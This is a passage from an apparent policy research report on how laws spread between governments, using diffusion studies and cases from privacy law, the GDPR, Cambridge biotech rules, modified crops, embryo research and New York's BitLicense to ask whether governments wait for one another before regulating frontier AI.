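| Outside pressure | No law until a stronger government or a lender demands one | Laws appear close to the deadline | Governments free of the pressure act just as early |
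| Gridlock | Bills appear but fail | Laws pass when control of the government changes | A government with enough votes still holds back |
| Sincere view that no rule is needed | Officials deny, even in private, that a rule is worthwhile | Laws follow new evidence of harm | Officials want the rule but hold back |

Several explanations can be true at once. An accident might end a waiting game, for instance.

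How long governments go without a law is weak evidence by itself. In the core model, two governments take 8.3 years on average to produce a first law, but they produce one in the first year 11 percent of the time and none in twenty years 10 percent of the time. Almost any single history is therefore consistent with the model. Comparing many policies would be more informative, because the model predicts shorter waits where governments can learn less from one another's experience, a difference that gridlock alone would not lead us to expect.

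Officials' statements are also weak evidence. A minister who dislikes a law can say that the country should not act alone, and one who hopes to free-ride has little reason to admit it.

A rush of laws can also be misleading evidence that governments were waiting for one another. When North Carolina decided to block new local smoking rules, it gave local governments three months to pass their own first. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the time before (Shipan and Volden, 2008, *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*). The deadline is enough to explain the rush, even if there was no new evidence that smoking rules work.

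### Why the order of adoption proves little

Suppose hospital costs rise at a similar pace in a group of neighbouring countries, and each country reforms once its own costs become unbearable. The reforms will come one after another and cluster geographically, even if no government considers what its neighbours are doing.

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, by Volden, Ting and Carpenter, shows that governments acting independently could have produced much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion. In the model, governments know where a new policy stands politically but not how well it works. The paper compares a version in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they learn from one another's experiments, and the two produce very similar results.

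Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, tested this on 49 simulated states arranged in a square. Each state starts with a poor policy and has ten chances to switch to one twice as effective, or to switch back. When states see exactly how well their own policy works but ignore their neighbours, about 20 percent end up with the better policy. When they also watch their neighbours, more than 90 percent do, and those states form an obvious cluster.

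Adam then made the results noisy, as they are in real life. A standard test checks whether a state is more likely to have a policy when more of its neighbours have it. With noisy results, the test found diffusion even among the states that ignored each other.

Reversals separated the two groups much better. When results were noisy, the states that ignored their neighbours reversed a switch in only 4 of 4,900 cases, while those that watched their neighbours changed policy two or three times in about 63 percent of cases. A government that repeals its own law while the same party is in power may be responding to what it sees elsewhere. However, Adam gave the neighbours' experience extra weight, which encourages reversals. The simulated states also never wait for another to go first, so reversals are a sign that governments learn from one another, but not that they wait for one another.

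### Separating learning from competition and imitation

Gilardi (2010) called learning "a particularly elusive hypothesis", because studies have struggled to distinguish it from competition and imitation. Shipan and Volden tried to distinguish them using smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They estimated what changed a city's odds of adopting each of three measures in a given year: smoking rules for government buildings, smoking rules for restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco.

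| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Local rules cover 10 percentage points more of the state's population | 49% higher |
| Competition | Many more people live within ten miles in cities without the rule (one standard deviation more) | 33% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the rule | About three times as high |
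| Coercion | The state has its own rule | 26% lower |
| Coercion | The state bans local rules | 94% lower |

These figures come from looking at each mechanism separately. When Shipan and Volden included all of them together, having a bigger neighbour with the rule raised the odds by only about 60 percent, because much of the apparent imitation was learning from other cities. The effect of imitation also fell by nearly half within two years, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This makes sense if cities copy a leader quickly but take time to judge a policy.

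Of these results, the competition result comes closest to evidence of waiting. Cities held back while their neighbours had no rule, which suggests that they feared losing restaurant customers by acting first, rather than that they wanted to learn from another city's trial.

The learning result is harder to interpret because it measures only the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden argue that this measure is reasonable because smoking rules turned out to work and cities rarely repealed them. But the measure cannot show that any council looked at other cities' results. If people across a state were turning against smoking, more cities would adopt rules even without learning from one another.

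### Do governments copy what works?

A better test is whether governments are more likely to adopt a policy after it has succeeded elsewhere. Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) found that successful children's health insurance policies spread between similar American states. This is evidence that states learn from one another, although some of them might have adopted the same policies without another state's example.

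In *Learning From Others*, Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet (2009) studied hospital finance in 19 OECD countries from 1980 to 2005. Many of these countries stopped reimbursing hospitals after treatment and began paying a fixed sum for each type of patient, partly to control costs. For each country and year, Gilardi and colleagues calculated whether the reform had been associated with slower growth in public health spending in other countries, giving more weight to clearer evidence.

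In 1985, other countries' results made no difference to the chance of reform. In 2000, a country was about 20 times as likely to reform if those results suggested a marked fall in spending as if they suggested a marked rise. Gilardi and colleagues had expected the effect to weaken over time. They suggest that it grew because the early evidence came from only one or two countries, so others had good reason to wait for more.

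This is strong evidence for the learning part of staggered experimentation. It is weaker evidence of deliberate waiting, since a minister who had never heard of the reform in 1985 would also have ignored its results. The data also combine the system's first introduction with later revisions. Gridlock played a part too. Until about 1994, countries where more political bodies could block a law were slower to reform, though this finding was less robust than the others.

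Governments may reform late because their beliefs change slowly, even if none is waiting for another to try the policy first. *Learning the Wealth of Nations* (Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri, 2011) models governments whose beliefs about market-oriented policies depend on their own and their neighbours' past experience. Estimated on a large panel of countries, the model fits a large fraction of postwar policy choices, including the slow adoption of liberal policies. It also predicts that governments would return to state intervention after a shock as large as the Great Depression. But a good fit does not rule out other explanations for the same choices, such as pressure from lenders.

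There is also some evidence that governments learn from one another's failures. American states are much more likely to abandon a policy if similar ones have failed in other states, but only if they have highly professional legislatures, according to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*. Governments might therefore learn less from a neighbour's failed law than the models assume.

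Some officials may not want to learn about other governments' policies. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Butler and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments within surveys of American municipal officials. The officials read about other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and could choose to learn more. Those whose ideology inclined them against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn more about it. Experiments give researchers more control than records of past laws, but these measured interest in information, not whether officials later changed a policy.

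### When party explains the pattern

The broadest evidence comes from DellaVigna and Kim, who found that since 2000, party has predicted the spread of American state policies better than geographic proximity has. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they scored from −1 to +1 how concentrated the existing adopters were among similar states, with 0 meaning the concentration expected by chance.

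The estimates for the 2010s imply that raising the score for nearby states from 0 to 1 multiplied a state's yearly odds of adoption by about 1.5. The figure was about 1.9 for states run by the same party, when that party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. Similarity in voters' policy views did not account for this.

The expansion of Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, shows how party politics could be mistaken for waiting. States could expand it at almost no cost, because the federal government paid for all of the new members' coverage at first and 90 percent later. Republican states mostly adopted late or not at all, although a larger share of their people would have benefited. Someone who looked only at the dates might think these states were waiting for results from the others.

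DellaVigna and Kim also found that, in the last two decades, one party gaining full control of a divided state government made laws aligned with that party more likely to pass but had no effect on bipartisan ones. This is better evidence of cause than the overall pattern.

The same data give little support to the idea that large jurisdictions naturally lead. California was among the first states to adopt a policy more often than any other state, but larger and richer states were not generally more likely to go first.

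These data do not measure how long states waited before the first law, because DellaVigna and Kim track each policy only from the date the first state adopts it. Policies that no state ever adopted are not in the data, so the most severe cases of systematic delay would be missing. The data also leave out repeals, so researchers cannot use them to look for the reversals that Adam recommends.

### Why AI laws are harder to study

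Frontier AI law has barely begun to spread, whereas privacy law has had decades. DellaVigna and Kim exclude policies with fewer than five adopters or less than three years of adoptions when they estimate how policies spread. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would fail both tests. Democrats controlled all three state governments, so shared party control could explain the pattern as easily as states learning from one another.

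Researchers would also need a measure of success. Gilardi and colleagues could use health spending, but a law against catastrophic risk aims to prevent events that may be very rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year without the law and a 1 percent chance if the law works. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who started out thinking the law was equally likely to work or do nothing should be only about 53 percent confident that it works.

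Incident reports would arrive sooner, but a rise in their number could mean either that AI has become more dangerous or that developers have become more honest. Comparing places with and without the law may not help either, because if a developer changes its safety testing to satisfy one state, people in other states who use the same model also benefit.

Governments may also disagree about what counts as success. Gilardi and colleagues cite Volden and Cohen's finding that American welfare reforms spread especially when they moved white people, rather than Black people, off welfare. With AI, one government might judge a law by the incidents it prevents and another by whether developers stay.

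Compliance costs and missed reporting deadlines are easier to count. If a legislature's records showed that it changed a deadline in its own bill because developers had missed the same deadline elsewhere, that would be good evidence of learning, even from a single case.

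## What does the spread of privacy law show?

Governments have been copying one another's privacy laws for decades, so there is far more evidence about how these laws spread than about how frontier AI laws do. American states copied California's laws on data breaches and on personal data in general. Other countries copied the European Union's data protection rules, now set out in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

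| | First law | In force | Early followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | California, September 2002 | July 2003 | About 20 states, 2005 |
| Broad state privacy law | California, June 2018 | January 2020 | Virginia, March 2021 |
| EU data protection directive | October 1995 | October 1998 | Canada and Argentina, 2000 |
| GDPR | April 2016 | May 2018 | Brazil, August 2018 |

### Breach notification

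In April 2002 a hacker broke into a database holding payroll details of about 265,000 California state employees, including legislators. That September, California became the first state to require organisations to tell residents when an intruder had obtained their unencrypted personal data. No other state passed such a law until 2005.

In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, revealed that fraudsters posing as businesses had bought people's records from it. At first it notified only about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to notify people. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified about 110,000 people in other states. About 20 states passed laws requiring such notice before the end of the year.

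The scandal was a shock to all the states, but the public heard about it only because California had already passed its law. Other states could see that the law revealed breaches and that without it their own residents would have heard nothing. Reports of AI incidents filed in California could have the same effect if they describe dangers that also exist in states without a reporting rule.

Evidence on whether the laws protected anyone came only after 46 states had adopted them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used states' different adoption dates to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent. By then, many states had softened California's version by requiring a letter only if someone was likely to misuse the data.

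South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass data breach notification laws, in March 2018. They more likely delayed because they had little to gain than because they were waiting to learn from other states. A company that has to notify customers in 48 states will often notify those in the other two as well. Most of what the two states could learn from the others was available years earlier.

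### California's law and Virginia's version

California's broad privacy law of 2018 began with Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had collected enough signatures to put a stricter version on the state ballot. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law by late June, and the legislature did so in about a week. It could not wait for another state to act first, because voters might have adopted the stricter version, which would have been much harder to amend.

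Virginia followed 32 months later, when California had been enforcing its law for only eight months. California announced its first penalty, $1.2 million from the cosmetics chain Sephora, in August 2022, after Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had also passed laws. These states could study California's text and the complaints of companies preparing to comply, but they had seen very little enforcement.

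Virginia's law is lighter than California's in most respects. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 30 days to fix a violation before it faces a penalty. California has a dedicated privacy agency, lets people sue over some data breaches, and protects employees as well as customers. Virginia is stricter on sensitive data, such as health information. It requires a company to get consent before using such data, while Californians have to ask the company to limit its use.

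Most later states based their laws on Virginia's text or on Connecticut's somewhat stricter version of it. Industry lobbying is part of the reason. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted Virginia's bill and had increased its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. A company that expects more states to legislate has good reason to supply a text it can accept, especially if Congress might later turn the most common version into national law.

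U.S. state privacy laws remain similar. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) finds that they have more in common than differences. The four laws passed in 2026, by Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, mostly keep to the usual framework, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). They brought the total to 23 states, according to a technology trade association's count reported in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) counts 24 because it includes Florida, whose law is aimed at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

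Party control does not explain this spread well. Democrats controlled Virginia's government when it passed its law, while Republicans controlled those of Utah, Texas and Tennessee. Privacy laws are therefore better evidence that states learn from or imitate each other than frontier AI laws are, since only states under Democratic control have passed the latter.

### Signs of waiting and of learning

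Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, gave the clearest statement of a wish to wait when he vetoed a privacy bill in June 2024. The bill would have let people sue some companies, and Scott objected that it would make Vermont a national outlier and hostile to business. He recommended Connecticut's law instead. The bill also contained rules on children's data similar to those in a California law that a court had blocked, and Scott wanted to see how that case ended before Vermont legislated.

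Scott's reasons match both motives for waiting: the disadvantage of acting alone and the value of another state's experience. He might have given the same reasons if he simply disliked lawsuits against businesses, but he signed a broad privacy law in June 2026, which suggests he was not opposed to having one.

States have also amended their laws. *Retrospective* (Francis and Stauss, 2025) describes how several states changed existing privacy laws in 2025, the first year since 2020 in which no state passed a new broad one. Maryland had already gone beyond the usual template in 2024 by banning the sale of sensitive data. In September 2026 Delaware's governor signed a similar restriction, with an exception for sales strictly necessary to provide what the customer requested. The advertising industry had opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive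 Data* (2026).

Delaware also extended its law to companies that handle the data of 10,000 residents, down from 35,000 (Wiley, *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*). The state might have learned from its own experience that the old threshold was too high. Maryland's ban had been in force for less than a year, so Delaware could have learned little from its effects.

California, the original leader, did not follow. That same month, its governor vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

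### European law and its copies abroad

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Other European countries wrote their own, and by the 1990s the differences between them threatened to obstruct the movement of data within the single market. A 1995 EU directive set common standards, which each member state wrote into its own law. The GDPR replaced it with a single law that applies directly in every member state, and raised the maximum fine to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

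The directive also restricted the transfer of Europeans' personal data to countries without adequate protection. A country that wanted easy access to European data therefore had a reason to copy the rules, whether or not the rules worked. Argentina passed its law in 2000, and the EU recognized its protection as adequate in 2003. Japan added safeguards for data from Europe and won the same recognition in January 2019, about a week before its trade agreement with the EU took effect.

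Brazil passed a law that closely resembles the GDPR less than three months after the GDPR took effect, too soon to judge its results. European influence was not the only cause. Brazilians had been debating a draft for years, and that spring news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

By 2023, 162 countries had data privacy laws, according to the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf. Many are much weaker than the European original. India's 2023 act, for example, lets the government exempt its own agencies.

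### What the GDPR did to investment

Economists have measured the GDPR's effects more thoroughly than those of any other law in this section. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in European and American start-ups before and after the law. They used a method called difference-in-differences, in which researchers assume that the gap between two groups would have stayed the same without the law and attribute any change in it to the law.

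After the GDPR took effect, European start-ups had 26.1 percent fewer investment deals a month relative to American ones. The fall was 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

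The effect was much smaller between 2016, when the EU enacted the law, and 2018, when it began to apply. A government that copied the law in 2017 because investors seemed calm would have acted before most of the effect appeared.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) then examined which investors had pulled back, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 in 24 European countries and the United States. Relative to American start-ups, European ones had 20.6 percent fewer deals led by American investors. Deals led by European investors fell by 13 percent, but the statistical evidence for that fall is weak.

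The EU lost an estimated $1.58 billion a year in deals involving American investors, roughly a twentieth of the venture capital invested in the EU in an average year. That figure rests on a statistically weak estimate that the amount invested fell by 10 percent. The number of such deals fell by as much as 26 percent in the first ten months, but the gap had narrowed to about 15 percent by the end of 2019, when the data end. American investors had partly adapted by joining more deals led by European investors.

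### Did the money move or disappear?

These comparisons can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money to the United States. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month. If the law prevents ten European deals, Europe has 90 and the United States still has 100, so Europe is 10 percent behind. If investors make those ten deals in the United States instead, Europe has 90 and the United States has 110, so Europe is 18 percent behind, although it has lost the same ten deals.

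Some American money probably did move from Europe to the United States after the GDPR took effect. American investors did more deals at home and fewer in Europe, although their deals at home had already been growing for years. A graph in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that European investors did fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, so the money they stopped investing in Europe does not seem to have gone to America. They either invested it somewhere the data do not cover or did not invest it at all.

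A later version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a third comparison, between industries that depend more and less on data. This helps avoid mistaking a recession that hurt all European start-ups equally for an effect of the GDPR. In data-dependent European industries, deals with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. The earlier finding that American investors pulled back therefore holds under a stricter test. But if some investors switched from data companies to other European start-ups, that would still make the measured fall larger.

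None of these figures isolates *F*, the loss from having a rule that others lack, because they also include the ordinary burden of the rule, which would remain if every country had it. The larger American retreat is a hint that *F* was above zero, since Americans could easily invest at home. But they also knew less about European law, which could have put them off even if their own country had passed the same law.

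### Apps and website suppliers

The most dramatic estimate of lost activity is for mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

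Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the paper had no comparison group and had overlooked Google's removal of outdated apps, which Google had announced in December 2017. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of revenue on Google's store.

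The comparison with Apple is imperfect, because Apple charges developers $99 a year and so probably had fewer neglected apps to lose. But the objection is strong enough that the one-third figure should not count as measured harm from the GDPR. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, though Google was also tightening its reviews at the time. If the GDPR caused even part of that fall, the lost apps were never made, so no other country gained them.

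Activity can also move from small firms to large ones without leaving a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but those in advertising persisted.

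### What the EU gained

The EU wanted better privacy for its own residents, and it got some. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive. This benefit did not depend on foreign governments copying the law, so it is not part of *A*, the gain from setting the template.

The spread of the template made it easier for European companies to exchange data with countries such as Japan. It also gave European regulators more influence, because regulators elsewhere work with similar concepts. Some companies applied the rules outside Europe too. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook instead switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from contracts with its Irish company to ones with its American company, so the GDPR would not cover them.

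Nobody seems to have reliably valued these gains, so it is impossible to say whether *A* exceeded *F*. There is little sign that the law gave European technology firms an advantage. Google and Facebook were among the firms best placed to comply, and European start-ups lost funding. The EU may still have been right to lead if it valued privacy and influence more than the lost investment.

The EU is now revising the law that others copied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and rules on cookies and AI. The Commission expects it to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part that postponed duties under the AI Act became law first.

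EU member states agreed on their position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI on such data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that this would create "massive loopholes".

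A leader correcting its own rule is what one would hope to see in staggered experimentation. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi had blamed regulatory burdens for part of the gap with the United States, so perceived results played a role. Companies and the American government were also pressing for lighter digital rules, and it is hard to tell how much each of these influences mattered.

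### Why Congress has not followed

The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in October 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). An association of privacy professionals was tracking 49 federal proposals, and only two of them, both narrow, had become law.

More than 20 states and most other countries have passed privacy laws, so Congress can hardly be waiting for someone else to act first. In 2022 a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Nancy Pelosi, a Californian who was then Speaker, objected that it would weaken the protections her state had gained by passing its own law early.

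The same dispute continues over the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans proposed in 2026. It would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, and it would override state laws on the matters it covers. Democrats say the override would end stronger protections such as Maryland's ban, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

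IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce defended the bill at a June hearing by saying "The model is proven". Many states have adopted something like it, but mostly before there was much evidence of how well it protected people. The number of adopters is therefore better evidence of what legislatures and companies will accept than of how well the model works.

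### Which predictions hold

The governments that led do not seem to have been waiting for others. Hesse acted when computers were still rare outside large organisations. California passed one law after an attack on its own records and another under threat of a ballot measure. These cases suggest that pressure at home can make a government lead even when following would be easier. The laws may still have come too late, because companies had been trading personal data for decades by 2018.

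Many governments that adopted privacy laws later did not wait for results from the earlier laws, although the order of adoption looks like staggered experimentation. Imitation of a prominent government explains some of the copying, but lobbying better explains why so many states preferred Virginia's text to California's. Japan's timing is consistent with trade pressure, and Congress's inaction is consistent with gridlock.

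No American state has repealed its broad privacy law, though when states try out laws at different times, some should also end up rejecting them. Either none of the laws has failed badly or legislatures have too little evidence to recognise a failure.

Privacy law is also a fairly easy case for governments that fear driving investment away, because a company gains little by moving its offices. The GDPR protects people in the EU even when the company is elsewhere. Solove points out that every broad state privacy law likewise covers companies outside the state that do business there or collect its residents' data.

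## What do genetic engineering and crypto show about industries that can move?

Privacy laws usually apply based on where the customer is, but the rules for laboratories and bitcoin mines usually apply where the work takes place. Genetic engineering and cryptocurrency were both new industries choosing where to locate while governments were still deciding how to regulate them. Biotech firms often accepted strict rules to stay near universities, while bitcoin miners shut down or hid within weeks of a Chinese ban. The two industries help show when *F*, the loss from regulating alone, is likely to be large.

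### A pause before any harm

In 1973 biologists in California inserted DNA from one organism into bacteria, which then copied it. Nobody knew whether bacteria with such recombinant DNA might spread disease. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to voluntarily pause two kinds of experiment. These were experiments that gave bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most work could resume, with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment.

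The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories by security, from P1 (lowest) to P4 (highest), and required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. They applied only to research with federal funding. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have covered private companies too, but passed none. The NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1978 as experiments continued without harm, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most kinds of experiment.

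This resembles the process that Acemoglu and Lensman model, in which each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the risk. Scientists could also learn about the dangers by testing them in secure laboratories, without exposing the public. Congress turned out to lose little by not passing a law, though the guidelines already covered most of the researchers doing this work.

### Why biotech firms chose a strict city

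Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, went further than the NIH. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how a newspaper report about a planned P3 laboratory at Harvard reached the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, in June 1976. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium that summer and later extended it by another three. It also asked a board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, whether the research would endanger the city. The board reported that the possible loss of researchers or funding "was never an issue in the deliberations". In early 1977 the council passed an ordinance that banned P4 experiments, made the NIH guidelines binding and set up a city committee to oversee the laboratories.

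Some research did leave Cambridge. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays in Cambridge, carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British military laboratory. But the universities could not move, so the city risked losing a few laboratories rather than its main employers.

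Companies came later and could settle almost anywhere. In 1980 Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, was looking for an American site, and one of its investors warned that the Cambridge committee would limit what the company could do there. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway, and internal documents found by Scheffler show why. Its scientific advisers considered being close to MIT or Harvard "of key importance", and its vice-president of finance wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while neighbouring cities had yet to decide.

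Biogen even helped to restore the rules. It pointed out that Cambridge had accidentally repealed them in 1978, then negotiated a new version that covered manufacturing. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a full annual review of its permit. It was about to spend millions of dollars on a laboratory, and once the laboratory was built, it could no longer easily threaten to leave. A company in that position may reasonably prefer a strict, stable rule to a lax one that may change.

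The Genetics Institute, another company with Harvard founders, first tried cities that had no such rules. In Somerville, 200 residents came to a meeting about the company's plans, and the city seemed ready to ban the research entirely. In Boston, hundreds more came, and the city wrote an ordinance while the company waited. The Genetics Institute opened a laboratory in Boston but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

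Banks gave companies another reason to want settled rules. Laboratory space could cost four times as much to build as offices and was hard to convert to another use, so they asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had its approvals. The state's biotechnology association later promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. By 2024, about 90 communities around Boston had their own versions.

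*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) also concludes that the ordinance helped anchor the industry. By 2000 the city had more than 40 recombinant DNA firms (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000, *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*). But this growth alone does not show that the rules helped, because the universities would have attracted companies anyway.

Like the Boston area, the San Francisco Bay Area had leading universities and became one of the world's main biotech centres, but some of its firms tried to avoid regulation. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville for a similar reason. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping that the city would not enforce them. Universities therefore probably determined which regions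 attracted the industry, while settled rules helped to determine where firms went within the Boston area. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) gives both universities and settled rules as reasons the firms stayed.

In Massachusetts, Somerville and Boston considered rules when a company arrived, and many later communities wanted to attract one. No disaster prompted the state's local ordinances. Communities could see that firms were willing to build under the Cambridge rules, though this was evidence about investment rather than safety. An accident tested those rules in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink and the company's president had to sample the sewers. The city still let Biogen build its pilot factory, and Vellucci attended the ribbon-cutting a year later and joked about the taxes the company would pay.

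### Modified crops and embryo research

For genetically modified crops, by contrast, the United States and Europe wrote different rules before farmers in either place had planted them on a large scale. In 1986 the US government divided oversight of the new products among existing agencies, under existing laws. The EU's 1990 directives instead required specific approval to release any genetically modified organism, so regulation depended on how a plant was made as well as on its traits.

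At first, European research grew under these rules. In 1996, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". This damaged trust in food regulators across Europe just as the first modified crops arrived, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. The EU approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

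A 2003 review for the European Commission found that applications for field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. About 39 percent of the companies and institutes that responded had cancelled projects. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

These figures don't distinguish the effect of the law from that of public opinion, because European supermarkets were also refusing to stock the products. But investment had grown under the 1990 directives and fell when the approval system stopped producing decisions. This is consistent with the Cambridge evidence that companies fear unpredictable rules more than strict ones.

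Countries that decided later did not simply compare the American and European results. Brazilian courts blocked modified soybeans in the late 1990s, but farmers planted seed smuggled from Argentina, which had approved them in 1996. Brazil legalised the harvest temporarily in 2003 and passed a permanent law in 2005. Argentina's experience influenced the Brazilian government through farmers who were already breaking the rules. In the EU, negotiators did not provisionally agree until December 2025 to lift most restrictions on gene-edited crops that conventional breeding could also have produced. By then American farmers had been growing modified crops for almost 30 years.

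Britain passed its law on embryo research in 1990, which was early by international standards but 12 years after the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation was born there. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended allowing research on embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The next year, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban the research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists therefore had good reason to want a settled law, much as Biogen did. The 1990 law adopted the 14-day limit and created an authority to issue licences.

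Germany banned the research the same year. The US Congress has barred federal funding for it since 1996 but has not restricted private research. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, moved from California to the University of Cambridge in England, where the government supported his work.

Little direct evidence exists on how the British law affected investment, but research output gives some indication. In 2008 the policy scholar Aaron Levine compared countries' output of papers on human embryonic stem cells with their output in less controversial fields. Britain produced more stem cell papers than its output in those other fields would predict, and the United States produced fewer. But the British law was permissive as well as clear, so this comparison cannot show how much clarity contributed.

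By 2016 at least a dozen countries had put a 14-day limit into law. They had evidence that a licensing system could work, but no experiment had shown that 14 days was a better limit than 10 or 20. They may have copied the number mainly because scientists and legislators elsewhere had already accepted it.

### New York's BitLicense

Crypto exchanges, where customers buy and sell digital currencies such as bitcoin, can serve people in a state without having an office there. New York finalised a licence for them, the BitLicense, in June 2015. A company needed it to hold money or digital currency for New Yorkers, wherever its offices were.

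At least ten companies left New York rather than apply for a licence by the August deadline, according to Roberts (2015), in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*. Those with offices in the state moved out, while others only stopped serving New Yorkers. Kraken, an exchange based in San Francisco, said the licence cost more than the New York market was worth. The application fee was only $5,000, but Coinsetter spent almost $50,000 on its application and Bitstamp about $100,000.

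Twenty-two companies did apply, including most of the best-funded ones, for which the cost was small compared with the market. But many waited a long time. By October 2016 New York had issued two BitLicenses and rejected four applications, and 15 were still pending (Fortune, 2016). It had issued only a handful by May 2018, when the head of ShapeShift, which had left the state, called the licence "an absolute failure" (Wieczner, 2018).

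Investors seem to have reacted differently. Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar (2024), in *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures*, examined more than 3,600 investments in crypto companies between 2010 and 2022. They counted each state's crypto rules in 15 categories. In states with a large financial sector, a one-standard-deviation increase in this count was associated with about 30 percent more venture capital. The study found no such link in other states.

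Aquilina and colleagues also studied the BitLicense and found that young crypto firms raised more money after its introduction, especially from foreign investors and those with little experience of crypto. They conclude that the rules made it easier for outsiders to judge which companies were sound.

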